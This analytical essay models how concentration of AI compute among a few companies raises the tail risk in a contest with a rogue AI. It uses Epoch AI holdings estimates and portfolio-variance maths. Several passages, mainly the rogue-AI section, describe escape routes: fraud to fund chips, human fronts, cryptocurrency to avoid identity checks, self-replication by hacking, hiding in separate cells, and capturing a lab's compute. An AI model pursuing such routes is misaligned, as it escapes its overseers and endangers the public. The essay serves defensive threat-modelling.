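# Compute concentration as a tail risk in a contest between defenders and a rogue AI

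## Why the defenders' share of compute matters

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and outside their control. One reason for optimism that people give is that AI systems need a great deal of specialised computing power, and companies and governments hold nearly all of it. A rogue AI would have only what it could steal, rent or buy. An objection is that a few companies hold most of that computing power, so losing a single one could undo much of the defenders' advantage. The formulas and worked numbers in this reference are illustrations and come from no published study. Estimates are given with their sources.

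### What compute is and what it buys

AI compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. It comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan.

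Chips differ in performance, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the total by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on published specifications, and performance on real work can differ. For example, one of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

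Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. 0.1% of the 20 million is 20,000.

Compute limits how many copies of an AI can run at once. Running a model takes arithmetic for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a given stock of chips can process a limited number of tokens a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses this limit to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models in 2025, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage statistics pointed to about 20 trillion, and combining the two methods gave 19 trillion.

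Epoch AI's researchers then divided the daily token total by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day. An estimate based on human thinking speed is about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. An estimate based on the tokens GPT-5 uses for software tasks that take a person an hour is 0.8 to 8 million, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Their combined median was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks the model can do. Scaled down in proportion, 20,000 H100-equivalents, a thousandth of the world's compute, would run about 290,000 of them. The interval is proportionally just as wide, but even its lower end, about 17,000, is still a large workforce.

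An operator can also use the same chips to finish a job sooner instead of doing more jobs at once. It can put more hardware behind each copy, which speeds up that copy's answers up to a point, or split the job among many copies.

Compute also governs how quickly better models arrive, because developers need it both for large training runs and for the experiments that lead to further progress, as Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* explains. These uses compete. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes an AI researcher that runs on the same chips its experiments need. If its ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, the laboratory should run no copies of it and use all its chips for experiments. A rogue AI would face the same trade-off with far fewer chips, and it would need some of them to earn money and stay hidden.

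### A rogue AI that starts from nothing

Suppose an AI has escaped its developer's control and owns no hardware. Its prospects depend first on autonomous replication, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, analysed this case in November 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In its account, the agents earn money by illicit means such as online fraud, spend it on chips or rented machines, copy themselves onto the new hardware, and hide from the authorities as they grow. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population reaching a large scale.

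Much of the argument in 2024 was about chips. Researchers who thought rogue agents would be hard to stamp out listed ways the agents could get them. They could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, receive online orders through intermediaries, or recruit humans to front fake AI start-ups that order in bulk. The agents could then keep the machines in ordinary office buildings or with data-centre landlords who ask few questions, and split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security, so that a raid on one would not expose the others. Renting looked even easier. One participant had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check.

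The reply was that it may be hard to stop a rogue AI from making money through crime but much easier to stop it from paying for compute, and that a larger rogue workforce is easier to find. Rogue agents would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improved their models, with a tiny fraction of the hardware. Scattered chips are also less useful than their number suggests. In one rough calculation from the debate, a model of ten trillion parameters ran across 20 servers with eight chips each, joined by an ordinary one-gigabyte-per-second link, and the link limited the chips to about 20 to 25% of their rated speed.

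The two camps disagreed less than this suggests. One participant who argued that rogue agents could survive a concerted effort to shut them down also said this did not mean they would get 5% of the world's AI chips. On that view, the world could keep them from getting most of the supply, and their position would worsen as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully. The disagreement was mainly about whether rogue agents could survive, and hardly anyone predicted that they would reach parity with the defenders. The main exception was a scenario in which legitimate developers paused their own work because of the danger, and rogue agents that kept going might catch up. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a version of the story-form forecast *AI 2027*, similarly describes about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026 and later about a million, which nobody can fully remove but which lack the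 compute to improve themselves much.

Apart from the story, these views date from 2024, and agents have become much more capable since. In 2025 tests by Black and colleagues, summarised in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), models could rent cloud machines and write self-propagating programs but could not complete the whole chain, and identity checks in particular stopped them. An agent with no legal identity has trouble with banks, but *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a way around part of that obstacle, since some model providers and cloud services already take cryptocurrency. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports replication by hacking, which needs no rental agreement and so presumably no identity check. The paper adds that an AI acting on its own initiative faces barriers that an AI worm released by a human does not. On balance, the case that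 a rogue AI could survive looks stronger than it did in 2024.

The case against parity has held up better because compute is expensive. One of the models in the hacking paper runs on two H100s, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour from cloud providers. At that rate, 20,000 H100s for a year would cost roughly $440 million to $700 million. A rogue AI could plausibly raise that much through fraud, though it would take a lot of it. A tenth of the world's compute would cost a hundred times as much, $44 billion to $70 billion, and OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A criminal enterprise of that size would have trouble staying unnoticed. A rogue AI would also have to keep adding compute to maintain its share. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and a rogue AI whose holdings stayed constant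 through such a year would lose two thirds of its share.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how easily chips can be diverted. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* counts almost 300,000 chips in specific allegations of diverted or missing chips, and cautions that the true number could be higher or lower. The median estimate is about 3.3% of the world total. Moving that many chips took many human buyers and sellers, who served customers in a large economy that wanted them. If a rogue AI somehow obtained all 660,000, the rest of the world would still have about 29 times as much compute.

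An AI that begins inside a large company has none of these supply problems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment" there.

### Odds of 999 to 1

A holder is an organisation that controls a block of AI compute, whether it owns the chips or rents them. The definition includes renters because the big developers often run on other companies' machines. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An intruder might reach those chips through either company, but a tally must count them only once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts compute under the developer that uses it, not under an owner that rents it out.

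The legitimate share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that stays under the control of its rightful holders. The compute ratio is the defenders' usable compute divided by the rogue AI's usable compute. If a rogue AI has 0.1% of the world's compute, the legitimate share is 99.9%, and if both sides can use everything they hold, the compute ratio is

99.9 / 0.1 = 999.

The defenders have 999 times as much usable compute as the rogue AI, but their odds of winning depend on how hardware turns into results. Some of the compute counted as usable may not be available for defence. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories were using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the rest was choosing advertisements and posts for social media feeds. If only a tenth of the legitimate compute joined the defence, the ratio would still be about 100 to 1.

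In a compromise, a holder loses control of some or all of its compute. The rogue AI may capture the machines and use them, or it may only disable them, and the two cases lead to very different ratios of the defenders' compute to the rogue AI's. For example, a holder might have 25% of the world's compute, about what Google owned at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. If a rogue AI with 0.1% disables all of the holder's compute, the defenders keep 74.9% and the ratio drops from 999 to 749. If the rogue AI captures all of it, the ratio drops to 74.9 to 25.1, or just under 3 to 1.

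### The objection

The legitimate share of compute is a sum of separate holdings, so it can fall in a single step when one holder fails. The optimistic argument instead treats it as one quantity, close to 100% and likely to stay there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 25% holder has a 1% chance each year of losing everything to the rogue AI. At the end of the year, there is a 99% chance that the ratio of legitimate to rogue compute is still 999 to 1 and a 1% chance that it is 3 to 1. The expected legitimate share is 99.65%, which converts to about 285 to 1, a ratio that still sounds overwhelming but matches neither possible outcome.

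If the same quarter of the world's compute were divided among many small holders, each with its own 1% chance of compromise, the expected loss would not change, because each holder's share would still be multiplied by 1%. But the whole quarter would be lost only if every holder were compromised in the same year. Concentration therefore raises the tail risk, meaning the probability of a rare and very bad outcome, without changing the expected loss. Here, that outcome is a contested fight, in which the compute ratio no longer makes the defenders nearly certain to win.

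The closest published version of this objection is in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He recommends that several non-profit labs cooperate on defence against rogue AIs, to avoid both a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of power. An op-ed, *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure*, explains that if one lab's system fell into the wrong hands or got out of control, the other labs would still be there to defend society because they had shared their research. The objection about compute applies the same reasoning to hardware.

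It rests on four assumptions, and a critic could reject any of them:

- A compromise yields usable compute. The drop from 999 to 749 would frighten nobody, so the objection needs the rogue AI to capture chips and keep running them long enough to matter, before their owner notices and cuts the power.
- Share of compute decides outcomes. The strategy-stealing argument, roughly that whoever has most of the resources can copy any plan a poorer rival might use, supports this. If 3 to 1 is still a safe margin, the loss of one large holder is survivable. If defenders need 100 to 1, much smaller losses become dangerous.
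- Holders fail independently. Plurality protects a civilisation, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), because its many institutions fail for unrelated reasons. A hundred holders with the same flaw in the same software could fall together, and dividing the compute among them would then have achieved little.
- The chance of compromise does not depend on size. A small holder may have a weaker security team than Google has, and a larger number of holders gives an attacker more doors to try. On the other side, the biggest holder is the most valuable target and probably draws the most determined attempts.

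## How the same average share can carry different risks

A small model makes the objection precise. Suppose n holders divide the world's compute among themselves, with shares w₁, w₂, … wₙ that add up to 1. (The rogue AI's own 0.1% is small enough to ignore for now.) In any year each holder has the same probability p of a compromise, and a compromise costs it everything. Both assumptions are crude, since real holders guard their machines with different degrees of care and many would lose only a part. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if holder i falls during the year and 0 if it doesn't. The legitimate share at the end of the year is

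S = 1 − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ).

### The average ignores who holds what

Each Xᵢ equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the items in the sum depend on one another. The expected loss is therefore w₁p + w₂p + … + wₙp, and because the shares add up to 1, this comes to p. The mean of S is

1 − p.

The expected loss doesn't depend on the individual shares, so dividing the compute among several holders leaves it unchanged, as in the earlier example of the 25% holder. This is true even if all the holders always fall together.

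### The spread depends on it

Variance is the average squared distance between S and its mean, so it measures how widely S varies. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as S, percentage points of the world's compute.

A single Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). In the variance of a weighted sum of such variables, each holder contributes its own variance times the square of its share. Each pair of holders also contributes twice the product of their shares times their covariance, which measures how much they tend to fall in the same years. The covariance equals the correlation r between the two holders' failures times their two standard deviations, which gives r × p(1 − p). The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the holders always fall together. The model assumes that r is the same for every pair.

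The last step is to add up the products of shares. The squared shares of all the holders sum to the concentration index,

H = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ².

Multiplying every share by every share, including itself, and adding the results gives 1, because the shares themselves add up to 1. The products of different holders' shares must then make up the remainder, 1 − H. Putting the pieces together, the variance of S is

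p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)].

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of one all-or-nothing event. H is the part that comes from concentration, and it shrinks when the compute is divided more evenly. The last term, r(1 − H), is the part that correlation adds back. If r is 1, the bracket equals 1 for any H, because a hundred holders that always fall together are in effect one holder.

Economists call H the Herfindahl or Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and competition authorities use it to judge how a merger would affect a market. It equals 1 if one holder has everything and 1/n if n holders have equal shares. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of holders. For four holders with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, H is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number of holders is about 3.3. Political scientists use the same formula with seats in parliament to calculate the effective number of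 parties.

The effective number can be far below the actual number of participants. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the index to the network of business ties between AI companies. The 740 companies in its compute and hardware part have an index of 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal companies. The index is 0.036 for companies that make or adapt models and 0.026 for data companies. The study also finds that concentration rises over time while the number of companies grows. These figures describe business ties and don't directly measure who controls the chips, but they show why a long list of participants is poor evidence of dispersal.

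Squaring the shares makes large holders count disproportionately. One holder with 25% of the compute adds 0.0625 to H, while twenty-five holders with 1% each add 0.0025 in total. Bank regulators use a similar principle, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests it as a precedent for AI companies. Regulators sort the biggest international banks into five buckets by their importance to the financial system and require banks in higher buckets to hold more capital. They keep the top bucket empty to deter any bank from growing into it.

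### The same formula in finance

The variance formula above is a special case of one that investors have used for decades. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) treats the return on a portfolio as a weighted sum of the returns on its securities. The variance of that sum depends on each security's share and on the covariance of every pair. Replacing the securities with holders, and giving every holder the same variance and every pair the same correlation, produces the formula above.

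Markowitz's argument for diversification applies to compute too. He rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return because it never gives a reason to prefer a diversified portfolio. Under that rule, the investor puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return, and if several tie, any mix of them is equally good. In the compute model all the holders tie, since each loses the same expected fraction of its compute. Markowitz notes in a footnote that if all securities have the same expected return, every portfolio does too, and the investor chooses the one with the smallest variance. With equal correlations, the even split has the smallest variance.

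Markowitz also wrote that "diversification cannot eliminate all variance." A portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), he called this limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance". In the compute model, it comes from the r term. As the number of equal holders grows, H approaches zero, but the variance approaches r × p(1 − p).

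The analogy is imperfect because an investor picks the weights, while nobody allocates the world's compute to minimise the variance of S. Its distribution depends on where companies find it profitable to buy and rent chips.

### One, four and ten holders

The table shows the results for one, four and ten equal holders, assuming p = 2% a year (an invented figure) and independent failures (r = 0).

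| Equal holders | Mean of S | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 14 points | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 7 points | 7.8% | 1 in 6.25 million |
| 10 | 98% | 4.4 points | 18.3% | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |

The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of holders, so going from one to four halves it. The chance that at least one fails is 1 minus the chance that all survive, which for ten holders is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. The tiny numbers in the last column shouldn't be taken literally, because they come from multiplying 2% by itself repeatedly, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

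A small correlation between holders greatly reduces the benefit of having more of them. With r = 0.2, ten holders have a standard deviation of 7.4 points, slightly higher than that of four independent holders. Adding more holders without limit would bring it down only to 6.3.

Dispersal replaces rare total losses with frequent small ones. With one holder, a compromise happens every 50 years on average and takes all the world's compute, whereas with ten holders one happens about every five years and usually takes a tenth. Whether dispersal is safer depends on how much compute the defenders can lose without losing the contest. Ten holders would be about nine times as dangerous as one if a tenth of the world's compute were enough for a rogue AI to win, but much safer than one if it needed half.

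### What the variance leaves out

Variance is the right measure of risk if we assume that harm grows with the square of the share lost. The average squared loss equals the variance plus the square of the average loss, so the mean and variance are enough to determine the expected harm. In the cases above, the average squared loss is 0.0200 with one holder, 0.0053 with four and 0.0024 with ten. Under this assumption, one holder is nearly four times as bad as four and more than eight times as bad as ten, although the expected share is the same.

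The direction of the result doesn't depend on the square. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), which treats reliance on AI as a form of leverage, contains a proof with a different convex loss function, in which losses are zero up to a threshold and rise in a straight line beyond it. In the paper's model, concentration among AI models makes their errors more alike, which raises the variance of the shocks, and the convex loss turns the extra variance into a higher expected loss. Similarly, if the harm from losing compute is a convex function of the share lost, meaning that each further point lost does at least as much harm as the one before, then splitting the compute among a larger number of equal and independent holders can never raise the expected harm.

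A fight with a rogue AI may not fit that description. Once the defenders have lost, losing another tenth of the compute does them no further harm. Harm might then be a step function of the compute lost, close to zero up to some critical loss and close to total after it. In that case the variance can mislead badly, because the risk depends on the chance of exceeding the critical loss.

Two worlds can have the same mean and variance but different chances of a large loss. In the first, four independent holders each have a quarter of the compute. In the second, one holder has half and thousands of tiny holders, also independent, divide the rest. The concentration index is 0.25 in the first world and very nearly 0.25 in the second, so both have about four effective holders. Both also have a mean share of 98% and a standard deviation of about 7 points. But the chance of losing at least half the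 world's compute in a year is 0.23% in the first world, where at least two holders must fall, and 2% in the second, where the largest holder's fall is enough. The first world is more likely to lose at least a quarter of its compute, with a 7.8% chance compared with 2% in the second.

Markowitz recognized that an investor may also care about the third moment, which measures how lopsided the returns are. He thought that judging by mean and variance alone suited cautious investment better than gambling. The distribution of S is extremely lopsided, with nothing happening in most years and all the danger in a few very bad ones.

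Risk managers therefore also use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In the worst 1% of years, the average loss is 100% of the world's compute with one holder, 31% with four and 21% with ten. Expected shortfall also distinguishes the two cases with the same variance, at 31% for four equal holders and about 51% where one company has half the compute. But the result depends on the cut-off. Over the worst 10% of years, the average loss is 20% with either one holder or four, because all the bad years fall within that 10% and are averaged with years that have no loss.

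No published work appears to apply this argument, that an unchanged mean can hide a larger spread, to holdings of compute. Bengio and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) both argue qualitatively against a single point of failure. The report warns that if hospitals, banks and other critical sectors all rely on a few general-purpose models, a flaw in one model could disrupt many of those sectors.

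The closest related formal result is in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026). They study a fleet of AI agents that run on the same model, and one of their proposed stress measures includes a Herfindahl index of shared models, prompts and tools. In their proof, each agent is harmed partly by its own independent mishaps and partly by a shock that hits the whole fleet. As the fleet grows, the independent part averages out, but the expected shortfall levels off above the expected loss, at a floor that depends on the size and probability of the common shock and not on the number of agents.

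The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but the proof applies to compute with little change. Suppose an event with a 0.5% chance each year would take down every holder at once. Half of the worst 1% of years would be total losses, so the expected shortfall at that level would be at least 50%, no matter how many holders there were.

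## Who holds the world's AI compute

The examples so far have used mostly invented shares. The best public source for real ones is Epoch AI, which separately estimates who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. The two lists differ because some of the biggest users rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI, for example, probably used more compute than any other AI laboratory at the end of 2025 but owned very little of it.

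### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The series stops there because the data for early 2026 were not final. An earlier version of the estimate, in Epoch AI's newsletter, put their share at about two thirds, up from about 60%.

Epoch AI converts chip makers' revenue into numbers of chips, then divides the chips among buyers. Through 2025, Google owned all its TPUs and Amazon all its Trainium chips, even those they rented out. Nvidia sells to everyone and doesn't publish a list of final customers, but it has said that the biggest cloud companies and Meta provide a little over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that amount using analysts' estimates and compares the result with what each company spends on buildings and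 equipment. For 2025, it attributed about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Google and Amazon. The combined share of these companies is more certain than the division among them, because Nvidia's statements constrain the total.

For most owners, the researchers then run the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, and report the middle result and a 90% interval. The table compares the results with the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), an article about the same estimates in the trade publication Network World.

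| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million (4.25–5.85 million) | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.31 million (1.87–2.84 million) | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 (811,000–866,000) | 4% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 3% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
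| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 16% |

The top five companies together hold about 14.3 million, or 71%, which matches the published total. Epoch AI rounds Meta's share to 10%. Google leads because of its TPUs, which make up about 3.7 million of its 5 million.

The Chinese figure covers many separate companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that the figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise it to about 8%, and adding the top of the range would raise it to about 13%. The smuggled chips would mostly come out of the "everyone else" row, because smugglers seem to get them through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. That row also includes dozens of small cloud companies that specialise in AI, government-backed projects outside the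 US, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. CoreWeave is by far the largest of the specialist cloud companies.

Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, to the company that seems to control the chips. Outside investors own part of some data centres, including Colossus 2, which the table credits to xAI. Epoch AI describes the conversion to H100-equivalents as most accurate for training models, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Running many copies of a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, so the shares may be less reliable for a contest in which both sides mostly run copies.

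Two of these figures are enough to put a ceiling on the effective number of holders. Google has 25%, and the other four have 46% between them. The squares of those four shares add up to the least if the companies split the 46% evenly, at 11.5% each. The concentration index is therefore at least

0.25² + 4 × 0.115² = 0.1154,

even if everyone else's holdings are too small to count, and the effective number of holders is at most 1/0.1154, or about 8.7. The separate figures in the table bring it down to 8.1 for the five companies, and CoreWeave and xAI bring it to 7.9. The rest hardly matters. If the remaining fifth of the world's compute came in blocks of 3%, each about as large as xAI's, the effective number would still be 7.5.

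In the model where each holder has an independent 2% chance of being compromised each year, an effective number of 7.9 holders gives the legitimate share a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, between the results for four and ten equal holders. But the effective number understates the worst single loss, because eight equal holders would have 12.5% each and Google has twice that.

### The users

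Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five US developers use for research, training and running their models. The count includes rented chips and excludes chips that a parent company rents to others or uses for unrelated work. The last column of the table compares each figure with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, not with the 20 million sold.

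| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

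The quality of the evidence varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales mix to estimate how many chips that represents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave almost the same number, 1.64 million chips. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but the memo may also be wrong.

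Neither Google nor Meta discloses how much of its compute goes to its AI laboratory, so the estimates for both laboratories involve a good deal of guesswork. Google has said that about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's models. DeepMind could have anywhere from 32% to 67% of Google's running chips, and Meta's laboratory could have between a third and four fifths of Meta's. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its compute is in two data centres that outsiders can track.

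The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million. The 16 million figure is based on the assumption that chips start work about three months after they are sold. If the delay were six months, only 12 million would be running and the five would have about half, although the longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google's and Meta's laboratories. Epoch AI (2026) doesn't yet cover Chinese developers but believes these five had more compute than any other developers.

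The five hold 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10% of their combined compute. The concentration index is 0.22, and the effective number of holders is about 4.5.

The same laboratories look much less concentrated when their compute is measured against the world total of 16 million H100-equivalents. The squares of their shares add up to 0.033, so the effective number of users could be as high as 31 if many small users divided the rest. That ceiling is too high because Google and Meta also use AI chips for search, advertising and social media. The estimates imply that Google as a whole used about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and Meta about 1.8 million. Treating each company as a single holder lowers the ceiling to about 19, and any large internal users at Microsoft or Amazon would lower it further.

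Compute is therefore less concentrated by user than by owner, but the gap may close. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Epoch AI gives an admittedly naive example in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. If they split that evenly, the effective number of holders would be at most about three. They may not be able to sustain this growth, since it would soon require chip production to expand much faster.

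Some holdings have changed since December 2025. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, that site's compute moved from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's. Anthropic has also ordered TPUs to own outright. Epoch AI expected about 600,000 of the newest type in 2026, equivalent to roughly 1.4 million H100s and enough to make Anthropic a larger owner than Oracle was at the end of 2025.

### The sites

Some threats, such as a fire or a power failure, can stop one data centre while its owner's others keep running. The table lists some of the largest sites whose capacity Epoch AI has estimated.

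| Site | Main user | H100-equivalents | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | about 550,000 (end of 2025) | 3.4% |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | about 510,000 (March 2026) | about 2.5% |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Anthropic | about 470,000 (end of 2025) | 2.9% |
| Amazon data centre, Mississippi | probably Anthropic | about 200,000 (end of 2025) | 1.3% |

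The Abilene share is calculated out of 20 million because most of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would have been running by March 2026. The site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and doubled in six months. Together, the four entries had roughly a tenth of the world's running compute at the end of 2025.

Compute is far more dispersed by site than by owner or user. If no site has more than 3.4% of the total, each squared share is at most 0.034 times the share itself. The shares add up to 1, so the concentration index is at most 0.034 and the effective number of sites is at least 29. This calculation treats the two Colossus buildings as one site. The main weakness is that Epoch AI's survey of data centres covers only a minority of the world's compute and could have missed a larger site.

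One or two sites can hold a large part of a laboratory's compute. Project Rainier's Indiana campus had about 40% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, assuming Anthropic was the campus's only user. The two Colossus sites had about 90% of SpaceXAI's.

### What the largest single losses would do

The table gives the compute ratio after a rogue AI with 0.1% of the world's compute captures everything that one holder has. This is the worst case, since a real compromise might yield only part of the holder's compute. The rows for owners use the 20 million chips sold, and the other rows use the 16 million in operation. The last column counts only the five laboratories' compute, so the defenders there are the remaining laboratories. In that column, the rogue AI still starts with 0.1% of all compute in operation, or 16,000 H100-equivalents.

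| What the rogue AI captures | Ratio against the rest of the world | Ratio against the rest of the five laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Google's whole fleet | 3 to 1 | – |
| Microsoft's whole fleet | 5 to 1 | – |
| Amazon's whole fleet | 7 to 1 | – |
| Meta's whole fleet | 8 to 1 | – |
| Oracle's whole fleet | 18 to 1 | – |
| OpenAI's compute | 8 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Google DeepMind's compute | 9 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
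| Anthropic's compute | 12 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute | 15 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| SpaceXAI's compute | 24 to 1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | 32 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

These ratios are approximate. If the world total stays at 20 million chips, the interval for Google's fleet gives a ratio between 2.4 to 1 and 3.7 to 1, though an error in the TPU count would also change the total. If only running chips count, Google has about 3.4 million of 16 million, and the ratio is about 3.7 to 1. The interval for OpenAI gives a ratio between 6 to 1 and 12 to 1. If only 12 million chips were running worldwide, the central estimate for OpenAI would also be 6 to 1.

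The relevant row depends on how the compromise happens. An intruder who took over a cloud company's data-centre management systems might reach the whole fleet, including chips that customers rent. A rogue AI inside a laboratory would start with access to the compute the laboratory uses, so the lower rows are a better guide to what it could take.

The right denominator depends on what the defenders need the compute for. The world total is right for estimating how much compute everyone could use against a rogue AI if they had time to organise. It includes chips that now do other work, which their owners would have to stop before running suitable models. The total for the five laboratories is right for a contest over who has the most capable AI, because the laboratories have the researchers and the leading models, and their chips already do this work. It is also right for the first days of a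 fight, before anyone else can join.

The laboratory figure probably understates the defenders' strength in a longer fight. Google could reassign chips from its other products to DeepMind's models, and cloud companies already run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. After losing OpenAI's compute, the defenders might start with an advantage of about 2.5 to 1, which would move towards 8 to 1 as other owners gave them their chips. For a contest lasting many months, the 20 million chips sold would be a better base for the estimate than the 16 million running, because the rest would be running by then.

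## What a compromised holder gives the rogue AI

The ratios at the end of the last section are based on a compromised holder's whole fleet moving from the defenders to the rogue AI. In practice, some of the machines may stop working for both sides, and the rogue AI can use the rest only until their owner notices and cuts it off.

### Captured or switched off

Capturing defenders' compute helps the rogue AI much more than stopping it, because captured compute also adds to the rogue AI's own small supply. If the rogue AI has 0.1% of the world's compute and the defenders have the rest, the ratio of their compute to its own is 999. If one percentage point of the defenders' compute stops, the ratio falls to 989. If the rogue AI captures that point instead, the ratio falls to about 90.

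The table shows what could happen to a holder with 25% of the world's compute, about Google's share.

| Fate of the holder's compute | Defenders | Rogue AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All captured | 74.9% | 25.1% | 3 to 1 |
| Half captured, half switched off | 74.9% | 12.6% | 6 to 1 |
| A tenth captured, the rest switched off | 74.9% | 2.6% | 29 to 1 |
| A hundredth captured, the rest switched off | 74.9% | 0.35% | 214 to 1 |
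| All switched off | 74.9% | 0.1% | 749 to 1 |

The defenders keep 74.9% in every row, so the differences come entirely from the captured part. If the holder has w per cent of the world's compute, and the rogue AI captures a fraction c of it while the rest stops, the ratio is

(99.9 − w) / (0.1 + cw).

With w at 25, the ratio drops to 100 to 1 when c is 2.6%, which for Google would be about 130,000 H100-equivalents. It drops to 10 to 1 when c is about 30%, or 1.5 million. So a rogue AI could greatly reduce the ratio without controlling a whole fleet, but it would still need a very large number of chips.

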